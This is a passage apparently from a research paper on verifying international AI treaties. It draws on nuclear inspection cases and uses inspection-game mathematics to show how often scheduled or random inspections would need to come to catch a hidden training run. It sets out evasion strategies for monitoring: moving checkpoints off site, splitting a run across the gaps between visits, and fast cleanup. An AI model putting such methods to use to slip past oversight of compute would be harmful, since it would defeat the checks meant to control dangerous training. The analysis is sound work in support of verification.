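If the run leaves a trace that nobody can remove, the cleanup can never finish. Any later inspection then exposes the run, and the time between inspections affects only how late that happens.

The formula covers only traces that the site's owner controls, such as stored models, logs, copies of the training text and the configuration of the machines. The owner cannot remove evidence that others hold, such as the power company's records of the electricity it supplied, satellite images, suppliers' delivery papers and what staff remember of their work.

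How much of the evidence a violator can tamper with depends on who the violator is. A company that breaks its country's law cannot alter the power company's records, but a government that breaks a treaty may own the power company, and it can threaten the staff. Foreign satellites and foreign suppliers are harder for it to influence.

### Four nuclear sites

#### Kalaye Electric, Iran

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2003) reports that Iranian engineers tested centrifuges with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002 at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran did not report the tests and dismantled the equipment at the end of 2002. When inspectors visited in March 2003, officials kept them out of one building, saying that it was a storeroom and that they had no keys. According to an August IAEA report with the same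 title, Iran was still refusing to let inspectors take samples in July. It allowed sampling in the second week of August, five months after the March visit.

By then Iran had removed walls and repainted much of the site, which it called normal renovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. The IAEA warned that the changes might make its samples less accurate, but the samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted the tests, which had used 1.9 kg of gas. It had earlier blamed the loss of that gas on leaking valves.

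The particles showed that Iran's declarations were wrong, but not exactly what had happened. Iran said that the highly enriched particles came from contaminated parts it had bought abroad. By September 2004 the IAEA found it plausible that this uranium had not come from enrichment at the site, according to Scoop's *UN Atomic Watchdog Urges Iran’s Accelerated Cooperation On Nuclear Programme*. Iran had no detailed technical reports on the tests to show inspectors, but they also learned from the personal notebooks that the man who had run the work until 2001 still had.

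#### Dair Alzour, Syria

Syria began building a secret reactor at Dair Alzour in 2001, and Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007. Satellite images from 24 October show that Syria had already cleared and leveled the ground, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). The IAEA's 2011 report under the same title adds that Syria removed much of the equipment, then demolished and buried the rest, all within seven weeks of the bombing. This is the best-documented cleanup time of the four cases.

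The IAEA did not learn of the alleged reactor until April 2008. It asked for access on 2 May, and inspectors arrived on 23 June, 52 days after the request and nine and a half months after the bombing. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at three related locations shortly after the agency asked to see them. The agency said this might have had nothing to do with the reactor, but Syria never explained it.

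Samples from the leveled site contained particles of processed uranium, graphite and stainless steel. Syria claimed the uranium came from Israel's missiles. Syria also pointed out that one sample held three particles, while four others taken within 30 meters held none. The agency considered the missile explanation improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution.

Even so, inspectors did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, and the particles were only part of their evidence. They also used other governments' images of the bombed building, the layout of the water pipes and the shipping papers for a large order of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. Syria said it had bought the barite for hospital treatment rooms, but the papers listed its purpose as acid filtration.

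Inspectors did not confirm that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor until after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Arab News' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site* (2025) reported that samples they had taken that year at the three related locations showed uranium particles at one of them, 17 years after the bombing. In August 2026 they watched diggers at the reactor site uncover cooling pipes and other infrastructure that matched a reactor's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

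The new authorities also showed inspectors a site that Syria had never declared. It held about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, and Al-Monitor reports that 55 of them were in fuel rods. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi said the reactor had been almost complete and that the old government had very possibly set off explosions to hinder an investigation. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board ended the investigation in September, which was 18 years after the first inspection.

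#### Parchin and Turquzabad, Iran

At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, the evidence had weakened much more by the time inspectors arrived. The IAEA had information that Iran installed a large cylinder there in 2000, suited to explosives tests for nuclear weapons research. Inspectors had last visited in 2005 and began asking to return in early 2012. In August 2015, NDTV reported that satellite images still showed vehicles, probable construction materials and a small new extension to a building.

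Inspectors got access that autumn, and the cylinder was not in the building. In its final assessment, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the agency concluded that Iran's activities since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. The samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose. But inspectors found only a few particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

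In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district on the edge of Tehran, held secret nuclear equipment. Inspectors took samples there about five months later, in February 2019. The containers Israel had pointed to were gone, but the samples held particles of processed natural uranium that Iran had not declared.

#### What the four cases have in common

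| Site | Delay before inspectors took samples | Changes on site | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, 2003 | 5 months after the March visit | walls removed, much of the site repainted | particles of enriched uranium |
| Dair Alzour, 2007–2008 | 9.5 months after the bombing, 52 days after the request | building demolished and buried within 7 weeks | particles of uranium, graphite and steel |
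| Parchin, 2012–2015 | about 3.5 years after the request | cylinder gone, building extended | a few uranium particles, too few to prove anything |
| Turquzabad, 2018–2019 | about 5 months after Israel named the site | containers gone | particles of natural uranium |

The delays show how long inspectors waited, and the owners may have needed much less time to clean up. Only the seven weeks at Dair Alzour come close to a measured cleanup time, and that job included burying a reactor building. The four cases are also a biased sample, because nobody can list the sites that an owner cleaned perfectly.

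Even so, some uranium survived every cleanup, including one that lasted more than three years. Detection depended just as much on tips from governments about where to look. Without those tips, no one would have taken samples at Dair Alzour, Parchin or Turquzabad.

### The dispute over 24 days

The argument over the 24-day limit in the 2015 Iran deal was about how long it takes to remove the traces of nuclear work. Critics, including Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, worried that Iran could empty and renovate a small site in that time. Supporters such as the US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, a physicist, argued that traces of uranium would remain. They could point to Kalaye Electric, where Iran had months to prepare and still failed to remove the traces.

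Both sides had a case, because they were thinking of different activities. Enriching uranium involves a gas that settles on pipes, floors and tools. But some work on a nuclear weapon, such as making centrifuge parts, testing explosives with substitute metals or running design calculations, needs no uranium. Twenty-four days after such work ends, a small workshop may look like any other. Whether 24 days was too long therefore depends on whether the forbidden activity leaves behind a material that is hard to remove and has no innocent explanation.

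Supporters could add that a long delay looks suspicious. Other governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND. An AI agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. But a state that admits inspectors on day 24 has kept to the rules, and the inspectors could object only to the delay.

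Training resembles the critics' examples more than the supporters'. It is a calculation, and it sheds no material.

### What a training run leaves behind

Uranium particles make unusually good evidence because they point to a specific activity and last for decades in places that cleaners miss. To play the same role, a trace of training would have to survive a cleanup and show that the chips had trained a forbidden model rather than done legal work.

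The trained model can be moved off site. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes as 16-bit numbers. A full checkpoint, which is needed to resume training, is typically about six times as large because it stores the parameters more precisely, along with running averages that guide the updates. The table shows how long it would take to copy these and other files from a run like DeepSeek-V3's to another site. Google's trial across four US regions used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is between the two speeds in the table.

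| What is copied | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 1.3 TB | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| One full checkpoint | 8 TB | 18 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Training text (14.8 trillion tokens) | 59 TB | 5.5 days | 13 hours |
| 100 full checkpoints | 800 TB | 74 days | 7.4 days |

These times are the size of the data divided by the connection speed, with four bytes for each token of text. A violator needs only the finished model, and large data centers often have faster connections than these. The copying could also start before the run ends. Copying is therefore unlikely to delay a cleanup by more than a few hours.

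Copying the model to another site leaves traces behind, and there seems to be no published figure for how long it would take to remove them from a site with 100,000 chips. Thousands of machines routinely record errors, temperatures and workloads, and other systems collect and back up those records, so the owner may not know where every copy is. One forgotten log could reveal the run, as dust revealed the enrichment work at Kalaye, but only if inspectors find the log and can trust it.

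Physical changes take longer to remove. If a treaty banned fast links between large numbers of chips, the cables would be evidence, much as rerouted pipes are in a centrifuge hall. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that xAI had started training on its original 100,000-chip Colossus cluster 19 days after the first rack arrived. Taking such a network apart might also take days or weeks, though this is a rough comparison. At a site that may legally train smaller models, the owner would not need to remove the network because it already serves a permitted purpose.

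#### Traces that might last

Chips wear out with heat and use, so heavy work probably leaves some mark on them. But legal work wears them out too, so inspectors would need a way to tell a month of training from a month of serving customers, and no one appears to have shown that this can be done.

The model is a more promising trace, because the violator wants to keep and use it. If an intelligence agency obtained a copy, the events the model can describe could help to date it. A model that can describe an event in June was trained on text written in June or later, so a state could not claim that it finished the training in May. However, a short round of fine-tuning could have added the newer information to an older model.

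A model's abilities are weaker evidence. An unusually capable model would raise suspicion, but inspectors could not infer from its abilities how many FLOP its training used, because a small legal run with better methods could produce a model as capable as one from a large illegal run.

#### What outsiders would know

Power records last, and a power company outside the violator's control would have no reason to alter them. They show how much electricity a site used, but a data center that switches from serving customers to training may use about as much as before. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use among the problems that researchers still have to solve. Satellite images can show a new building or more cooling equipment, which helps to find undeclared sites, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing.

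People who know about the run are probably the most lasting source of evidence, since they may talk years later. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews among the methods states could use soonest, because they need no new technology, but rate the effectiveness of both as unclear. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well staff can lie.

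A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If each of n people who know about a run has the same independent chance p of reporting it, then:

chance that someone reports it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows about the run independently has a 1% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20. The 1% is only an illustration, and it is doubtful that people would decide independently, because a government that frightens one employee is likely to frighten the others. A short run may also need fewer people. Baker and colleagues wrote about projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while a run just above the MIRI draft's limit could take about a day at a large site.

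### A quantity nobody has measured

At a declared site where fast networks are legal, cleanup may take only days. The operator can move the files off site within hours and leave the machines in place, and there is no known minimum time for the rest of the work. This estimate is much weaker than the others in the comparison. Developers have published how long training runs take, and treaties specify notice times and numbers of visits, but the estimate of cleanup time relies on reasoning about files and on nuclear cases that may not apply to AI training.

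Uncertainty about cleanup time matters more as runs get shorter. For the reference site's 23-day run, the exposure window is 24 days if cleanup takes one day and 53 if it takes a month. For a one-day run, the same cleanup times give a window of 2 days or 31 days.

Researchers could measure cleanup time with an exercise. One team would train a model at a cooperating data center and then clean up. A second team would inspect the site after a randomly chosen interval, and would also inspect similar sites where no run had taken place, to see how often it raised a false alarm. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for tests in which experts try to defeat a verification system, but their list covers monitoring technology, not cleanup time. The organizers would probably have to keep some results secret, since a list of the traces the first team missed would help violators as much as inspectors.

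## Whether a run and its cleanup fit between scheduled visits

Inspectors could start visiting data centers without waiting for new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to check how people use AI chips, rates periodic visits as ready to deploy, but adds that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The argument that a violator could use the time between visits goes like this:

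1. The operator knows the date of the next visit.
2. The run takes D days.
3. Cleanup takes C days.
4. After the cleanup, nothing at the site shows that the run took place.
5. Therefore the run escapes if D + C is less than the inspection interval.

### How well the premises hold

Air pollution data provide good evidence that people exploit known inspection dates. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors record only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. Using satellite data, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found that the air around these monitors was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

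The inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency reported a similar pattern in September 2025, according to the news site Oil & Gas Watch. Soot levels were about 4% higher when daily monitors were down, and 9% higher when monitors that record every third day were down. The inspector general found no proof of deliberate cheating at any site, though the agency publishes its monitoring schedule online.

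These effects are small, but they are averages over many polluters who had little reason to work together. A state that had decided to break a treaty would have a much stronger reason to plan around the inspection schedule. Air pollution is a closer comparison to a training run than missiles are, because the wind removes the evidence before the next reading.

An operator can sometimes predict a gap between inspections even without a published schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* describes a classic model in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover, and the other player can count the visits. Similarly, the operator of a chemical plant that has had its two routine inspections for the year knows that no other routine visit will come until the next year. Marvin Miller, the physicist whom Cochran quotes, described how the operator of an enrichment plant could feed undeclared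 uranium into the centrifuges once the inspectors had left after their monthly visit.

The run durations are for the reference site. Runs elsewhere could take longer, because many clusters reach lower utilization, or less time, because the largest sites are faster. Cleanup time is much less certain because nobody has measured it. The main table assumes cleanup takes 7 days, and a second table repeats the test with 1 and 30 days.

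Whether inspectors would find signs of a finished run depends on what they check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that inspectors under the main US–Russian missile treaties relied mostly on simple methods, such as counting missiles and measuring their length. Counting and measuring equipment in a data center would give the same result before and after a prohibited run. A record that the operator could not alter would still show the run after cleanup, so the tables assume that no such record exists.

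### The gap test

The first table shows how many days a violator would have left before the next visit if cleanup took 7 days. A dash means the visit would come before cleanup was finished. Visits are spaced evenly over a 365-day year, so monthly visits are 30.4 days apart and quarterly visits 91 days apart.

| Run size (FLOP) | Share of site used | Run duration | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
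|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | all | 5.6 hours | – | 23 | 84 | 358 |
| 10^25 | all | 2.3 days | – | 21 | 82 | 356 |
| 10^26 | all | 23 days | – | 0.3 | 61 | 335 |
| 5×10^26 | all | 116 days | – | – | – | 242 |
| 10^24 | a tenth | 2.3 days | – | 21 | 82 | 356 |
| 10^25 | a tenth | 23 days | – | 0.3 | 61 | 335 |
| 10^26 | a tenth | 231 days | – | – | – | 127 |
| 5×10^26 | a tenth | 3.2 years | – | – | – | – |

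If the site used all its chips, the largest run would fit only between yearly visits. The 10^26 FLOP run would fit between monthly visits, with about six hours left after cleanup. That margin is about 1% of the run's duration, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because chips slow down in the midday heat. If the visits were exactly 30 days apart, the cleanup would finish about four hours too late. Relying on this gap would be unwise at the reference site, but a faster site would have days to spare.

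No run in this table can be finished and cleaned up between weekly visits, but only because the 7-day cleanup takes the whole week. The next table shows the most frequent visit schedule that would still leave enough time for each run with shorter and longer cleanups.

| Run size (FLOP) | Share of site used | 1-day cleanup | 7-day cleanup | 30-day cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | all | weekly | monthly | monthly |
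| 10^25 | all | weekly | monthly | quarterly |
| 10^26 | all | monthly | monthly | quarterly |
| 5×10^26 | all | yearly | yearly | yearly |
| 10^24 | a tenth | weekly | monthly | quarterly |
| 10^25 | a tenth | monthly | monthly | quarterly |
| 10^26 | a tenth | yearly | yearly | yearly |
| 5×10^26 | a tenth | none | none | none |

For the largest runs, cleanup time hardly matters, because training alone takes months. For runs of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, cleanup takes up most of the exposure window, so a treaty body would need to know how long cleanup takes before choosing an inspection interval. With a one-day cleanup, a violator using the whole site could finish either run between weekly visits. The 10^24 FLOP run with a 30-day cleanup fits between monthly visits with about four hours to spare, but this assumes an optimistic training time. It would not fit if training took 20 hours, which is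 more realistic for a large model.

### Dividing a run among several gaps

Both tables assume that a run must start and finish between two visits. Training software does not require this, because developers regularly save checkpoints and can resume from any of them. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting pretraining speed, a checkpoint preserves the complete training state, including the random number generators' seeds.

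Some clusters interrupt training on purpose. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 A100s whose scheduler stops jobs when other work needs the chips. When the scheduler signals a job to stop, the job saves a checkpoint and later resumes from it. Jobs typically save a checkpoint every five minutes, and saving or loading one takes a few seconds. *TrainMover* (2024) distinguishes such expected interruptions, including scheduled maintenance, from sudden crashes. Operators could pause a prohibited run in the same way before an announced inspection, but they would also have to remove its traces.

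Suppose that visits come every I days, and that each cleanup, including the later restart, takes C days. Each gap then leaves I − C days for training:

gaps needed = D ÷ (I − C), rounded up

total time = D + gaps needed × C

With monthly visits and a cleanup time C of 7 days, each gap leaves a little over 23 days for training. The 116-day run needs five gaps and five cleanups, so it takes 116 + 35 = 151 days, 30% longer than without inspections. The table shows the total time for the same run under other schedules, with the number of gaps in brackets.

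| Visits | 1-day cleanup | 7-day cleanup | 30-day cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 136 days (20) | impossible | impossible |
| Monthly | 120 days (4) | 151 days (5) | 23 years (278) |
| Quarterly | 118 days (2) | 130 days (2) | 176 days (2) |

If operators divide a run into segments and clean up before each visit, a run that could otherwise escape only yearly visits can escape monthly ones, and even weekly ones if cleanup takes a day. The condition for escaping detection changes from D + C < I to C < I, where D is the run's duration, C is the cleanup time and I is the interval between visits. Duration then affects only how long the violation takes. A treaty body can therefore rule out a divided run only by visiting at intervals no longer than the cleanup time.

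A violator who divides a run between visits must still finish it in a reasonable time. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth doing at today's rate of progress. With monthly visits, the divided run would stay within nine months as long as each cleanup took no more than 17 days. Under Rahman's limit of 740 days for a world with a treaty, each cleanup could take up to 25 days.

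Longer visits help a little. If inspectors stayed for three days each month, the chips would have to do legal work during that time as well, and the 116-day run would take about 173 days.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with small thefts. The IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium is meant to catch the sudden diversion of a large amount. Cochran described a slower method at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Accounting errors at such plants are 0.5% to 1% of the material processed, so an operator can hide small losses within them. He estimated that an operator could divert enough plutonium for a bomb within a year at a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, and within about a month at a large commercial plant. Detection would be unlikely, he wrote, "absent an informer". Like a developer who divides a training run, the operator accepts a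 delay to stay below what each check can detect.

Scheduling announced visits closer together is not enough to give assurance that no prohibited run took place. If cleanup takes a day, inspectors would have to come more than once a day, which in practice means staying at the site. As Scher and colleagues point out, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Placing two at each of the 99 large data centers that Epoch AI tracks would take about 200 people, twice the number of chemical weapons inspectors. They would still need cameras and other equipment to watch every chip around the clock.

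The MIRI draft avoids gaps between visits by requiring continuous on-site verification of how chips are used. If the available methods cannot show that chips are doing legal work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that such a regime would be technically sufficient at known sites, because in the worst case the operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. They also argue that a lower threshold does not by itself weaken the regime, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. A lower threshold does make scheduled visits less effective, because shorter runs can then exceed it.

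### What a divided run would cost the violator

#### Work that does not get done

If a busy site trains a prohibited model, someone may notice the missing computing power. The reference site has 73 million chip-hours a month, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 56 million of them, so customers would lose most of their service for that month. DeepSeek reports that its scheduler helps keep its cluster 99% in use, and at a site that busy, a prohibited run would push out other work.

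*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a formal version of this check, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator must then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

Dividing a run makes this accounting harder. A 10^26 FLOP run completed in one month takes 76% of the site's chip-hours for that month, so inspectors can hardly miss it. If the same run is spread over a year in the gaps between inspections, it takes only 6% of the year's chip-hours, and inspectors would have to verify at least 94% of them to rule it out. For a 10^24 FLOP run, they would have to verify all but 0.06%.

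No accounting method is likely to be that precise. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job can use more operations than the model needs. An operator could declare a wasteful legal job, run an efficient version, and use the time saved for something else. Large data centers average 60% to 80% power use, which suggests that many sites also have spare capacity. A state could also use a site with no outside customers who might complain.

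The site's electricity use gives inspectors another clue. When a large job starts or stops, tens of thousands of chips change their power use at once. Meta reported sudden swings of tens of megawatts across the data center while training Llama 3. Power records that showed a swing shortly before every inspection and another soon after would look suspicious. But five visits provide few data points, and ordinary training jobs also stop often. The operator could also reduce the swings by switching the chips to legal work as the forbidden run stopped.

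#### Idle chips

A site that stops for cleanup still has to pay for its chips. *TrainMover* notes that developers expect large clusters to run at peak efficiency to recover their cost. At roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. If the owner spreads that over four years, each idle day costs about $2.1 million, or about $75 million for the 35 days of cleanup in the monthly example.

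A company might hesitate to lose $75 million, but a government willing to break a treaty for the model probably would not. The loss could also be much smaller, because once the operators have moved the checkpoint off site, most of the chips can return to ordinary work while staff remove logs and files.

#### More chances to fail

A violator who divides a run across several gaps between inspections has to clean up perfectly before every visit, rather than once. If each cleanup has the same independent chance q of leaving something that inspectors find, the chance of discovery after k cleanups is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

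If q is 5%, a figure used only for illustration, a run that fits in one gap between visits has a 5% chance of discovery. With a 7-day cleanup, the 116-day run needs two cleanups under quarterly visits, for a 10% chance of discovery, and five under monthly visits, for a 23% chance. With weekly visits and a one-day cleanup, the run needs 20 cleanups, and the chance rises to 64%.

More frequent visits therefore make a divided run riskier for the violator, but not impossible. How much riskier depends on how often the staff make mistakes, which nobody knows. The formula probably overstates the risk for a careful team, because staff who have passed one inspection know what the inspectors look for. But a forgotten copy of a log stays at the site, and inspectors get another chance to find it at each visit.

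Repeated stops may also reveal the run to staff who weren't told about it. Technicians might notice that the same machines stop a week before every inspection and start again when the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues think such programs could still work if developers split their work among many small clusters, where inspectors would struggle. A divided run also lasts longer, which gives a worried employee more time to report it.

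Dividing a run between inspections works only if each cleanup removes all evidence of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, analyzed a system in which chips keep records of their own work and inspectors check a random sample of chips in each period. A violator could use fewer chips over more periods, which would make each sample less likely to include a chip from the run but give inspectors more samples before the run ended. Shavit calculated that these effects nearly cancel out, and that stretching the run would raise the violator's chance of escaping by less than 5%.

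## How often unpredictable inspections would have to come

Every method of hiding a training run between scheduled inspections depends on knowing when the next one is due. If inspectors pick their dates at random and keep them secret, the operator of a data center cannot use past visits to predict the next. Some gaps between visits will still be long enough to hide a run, but the operator cannot tell which ones until they are over.

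### The chance of a visit in the exposure window

Suppose that inspectors visit a site λ times a day on average, at times that do not depend on one another, and that the exposure window lasts W days. Cut the window into n short slices. The chance of a visit in any one slice is about λW/n, so the chance that no visit comes in any of them is (1 − λW/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λW), which gives:

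chance of at least one visit in the window = 1 − e^(−λW)

At the reference site, a run of 10^26 FLOP and a week of cleanup take about 30 days in total. With 12 random visits a year, the expected number of visits in that window, λW, is 12 × 30 ÷ 365, or 0.99, and the chance of at least one visit is 63%. If the 12 visits were evenly spaced, the same run and cleanup could fit between two of them with a few hours left over.

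Solving the formula for the number of visits needed to reach a chance P gives:

visits per year = 365 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − P)) ÷ W

This is about 840 ÷ W for a 90% chance and 253 ÷ W for a 50% chance.

| Exposure window | Example | Visits a year for 50% | Visits a year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 days | 5×10^26 FLOP at the reference site, no cleanup | 2 | 7 |
| 54 days | DeepSeek-V3's run, no cleanup | 5 | 16 |
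| 30 days | 10^26 FLOP at the reference site, 7-day cleanup | 8 | 28 |
| 7 days | a run of a few hours, 7-day cleanup | 36 | 120 |
| 2.3 days | 10^25 FLOP at the reference site, no cleanup | 110 | 365 |

Raising the chance of catching a run from 90% to 99% doubles the number of visits needed. A 50% chance that inspectors overlook a run in progress also doubles it, and they could plausibly overlook one. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that inspectors could detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

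With thirteen evenly spaced inspections a year, at least one would always fall within a 30-day window, if the operator couldn't clean up early. Random inspections would have to come 28 times a year to have a 90% chance of falling within it. Random dates cluster, so even at 28 inspections a year, about three gaps in an average year would last longer than 30 days.

A treaty body could avoid long gaps by visiting once a month on a random day, but after each visit the operator would know that no inspector was coming back until the next month. A run with a 10-day window would fit into the remaining days in about two months out of three. A daily lottery would avoid this problem because the chance of a visit would not depend on when the last one happened. With a 7.4% chance each day, a site would get 27 visits a year on average, and a 30-day window would pass without a visit only 10% of the time.

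Random visits also remove the advantage of splitting up a run. With scheduled visits, the operator of the reference site could fit a 116-day run into five monthly gaps and clean up at the end of each. With random visits, each extra cleanup adds to the time during which an inspector could detect the run. An unbroken run with a 7-day cleanup is exposed for 123 days, and with seven random visits a year, there is a 91% chance that at least one falls in that period. Splitting the run into five pieces raises the exposure to 151 days and the chance to 94%.

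### Notice

The formula counts every visit in the window, but a visit exposes the run only if the notice is shorter than the cleanup the operator still has to do. During the run that is the whole cleanup, and afterward it is whatever remains. So the window that matters is:

- run duration + cleanup time − notice time, if notice is shorter than cleanup
- zero, if notice is as long as cleanup or longer

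The table shows how many visits a year the reference site would need for a 90% chance of detection, using notice times from existing agreements.

| Notice time | 10^26 FLOP, 1-day cleanup | 10^26 FLOP, 7-day cleanup | 10^24 FLOP, 7-day cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (centrifuge halls) | 35 | 28 | 118 |
| 24 hours (IAEA minimum for plutonium) | impossible | 29 | 135 |
| 32 hours (New START) | impossible | 29 | 142 |
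| 5 days (longest delay in a chemical weapons challenge inspection) | impossible | 33 | 377 |

Whether inspectors give two hours' notice or five days' makes little difference for a long run with a slow cleanup. For a short run, cleanup takes up most of the time in which an inspection could detect it, so each extra day of notice removes a large part of that time.

Cleanup would probably take less than 7 days if the violator expected surprise visits. It would send checkpoints to another site throughout the run, keep its logs on a few machines, and have legal jobs ready to start. Making the site look compliant might then take a couple of hours, so even the notice inspectors give at centrifuge halls, where operators would have to reroute pipes to hide a violation, could be too long.

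A treaty could order the site to stop changing its machines and storage as soon as a visit is announced, much as New START ordered bases to stop moving weapons. But until the inspectors arrived, nobody outside could tell whether the operator had obeyed. Basing inspectors near the largest sites would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) points out that a facility may be unable or unwilling to let inspectors in at 2:17 on a Sunday morning.

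### Inspection games

The random-visit formula assumes that inspectors can visit at the same rate forever and that the violator picks a starting date without tracking their visits. In practice, inspectors have a limited number of visits, and a violator watches how many they have used. Game theorists have studied this contest since the early 1960s.

#### A fixed number of visits

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections. His examples were weapons on an assembly line and tremors that might be nuclear tests. His game has n periods, and the inspector can visit in only m of them, where m is less than n. The violator can count the visits and cheats in at most one period. The inspector catches the violation only by visiting in that period, so the model is a good fit for a training run whose traces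 disappear.

Take two periods and one visit. Getting away with a violation is worth 1 to the violator, getting caught costs 1, and complying is worth 0. Let p be the chance that the inspector comes in the first period. A violator who cheats at once gains 1 with chance 1 − p and loses 1 with chance p, for an average of 1 − 2p. A violator who waits can cheat safely in the second period if the inspector has already come, and otherwise does best to comply, for an average of p. The inspector's best choice makes the two equal:

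1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3

The violator then gains 1/3 on average either way. A coin toss between the periods would be worse for the inspector, because the violator would wait and gain 1/2. The inspector should save the visit more than half the time, because using it leaves no inspection for the rest of the game.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general solution. With Dresher's payoffs, the violator's average gain is:

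C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Divide a year into 12 months and suppose that a run and its cleanup take one month. The violator's average gain is 0.85 if the inspector has one visit, 0.55 with three visits, 0.18 with six and 0.01 with nine. The visits do much more good when they cover a large share of the periods. For a run that takes two or three days, the year has well over a hundred periods, and nine visits would hardly matter.

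Von Stengel also considers a violator who can cheat more than once, with a different reward each time. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft completes a bomb. A divided training run has the same structure, since most of its value comes with the final segment. If a run needs five of the 12 months and is worthless until it is complete, three visits reduce the violator's average gain from 0.55 to 0.12. This calculation favors the violator, because it assumes that a violator caught early loses only the unfinished run. The inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many segments the violator has finished, so inspectors can follow it without knowing that number.

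The inspector does even better by announcing the odds of a visit but not its date. In the two-period game, the violator cheats in five cases out of nine if neither player commits to anything. If the inspector publicly commits to the one-third chance, the violator cheats only after the inspector has used the visit, which happens in one case out of three. An AI treaty could prevent even that cheating by fixing the average number of visits a year instead of a maximum, so that the visits never run out.

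#### Time until detection

A different family of games suits violations that stay detectable once they have begun, where the violator wants the violation to go unnoticed for as long as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger trace the basic version to a 1982 paper by Diamond about machines that break down without anyone noticing. In it, a thorough inspection at the end of a fixed period always finds the violation. Before then, the inspector makes k visits that the violator cannot see.

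For a 90-day period and one visit, Diamond's solution is to draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and visit on this day:

90 × (1 − e^(−U))

If U is 0.5, the inspector comes on day 35. The visit never falls after day 57, because the final inspection would soon catch a violation that started later. The violator's best strategy is to have a 37% chance of starting at once and otherwise to start at a random time before day 57. Detection then takes 33 days on average, or 37% of the period. The average falls to 21% of the period with two visits and 15% with three. For a larger number of visits, k, it is close to 1 ÷ (2k + 2/3) of the period, so 12 hidden visits in a year would find a lasting violation after about 15 days on average.

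A data center's operator can see when an inspector visits. Avenhaus and Krieger associate unseen inspections with instruments and remote surveillance. For visits in person, they describe a model by Avenhaus and Canty (2005) in which the violator sees each visit and then decides whether to start. If inspectors always recognize a violation, they should space their visits evenly, and with k visits, detection takes 1 ÷ (k + 1) of the period on average. With one visit in 90 days, they should come on day 45. The violator then gets 45 days whether it starts on the first day or just after the visit.

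Inspectors who might miss a violation should come earlier. If they miss half of all violations, the best date for the visit is day 30. A violator who starts on the first day is then caught on day 30 half the time and on day 90 otherwise, so the violation lasts 60 days on average. A violator who starts just after the visit is caught on day 90, also after 60 days.

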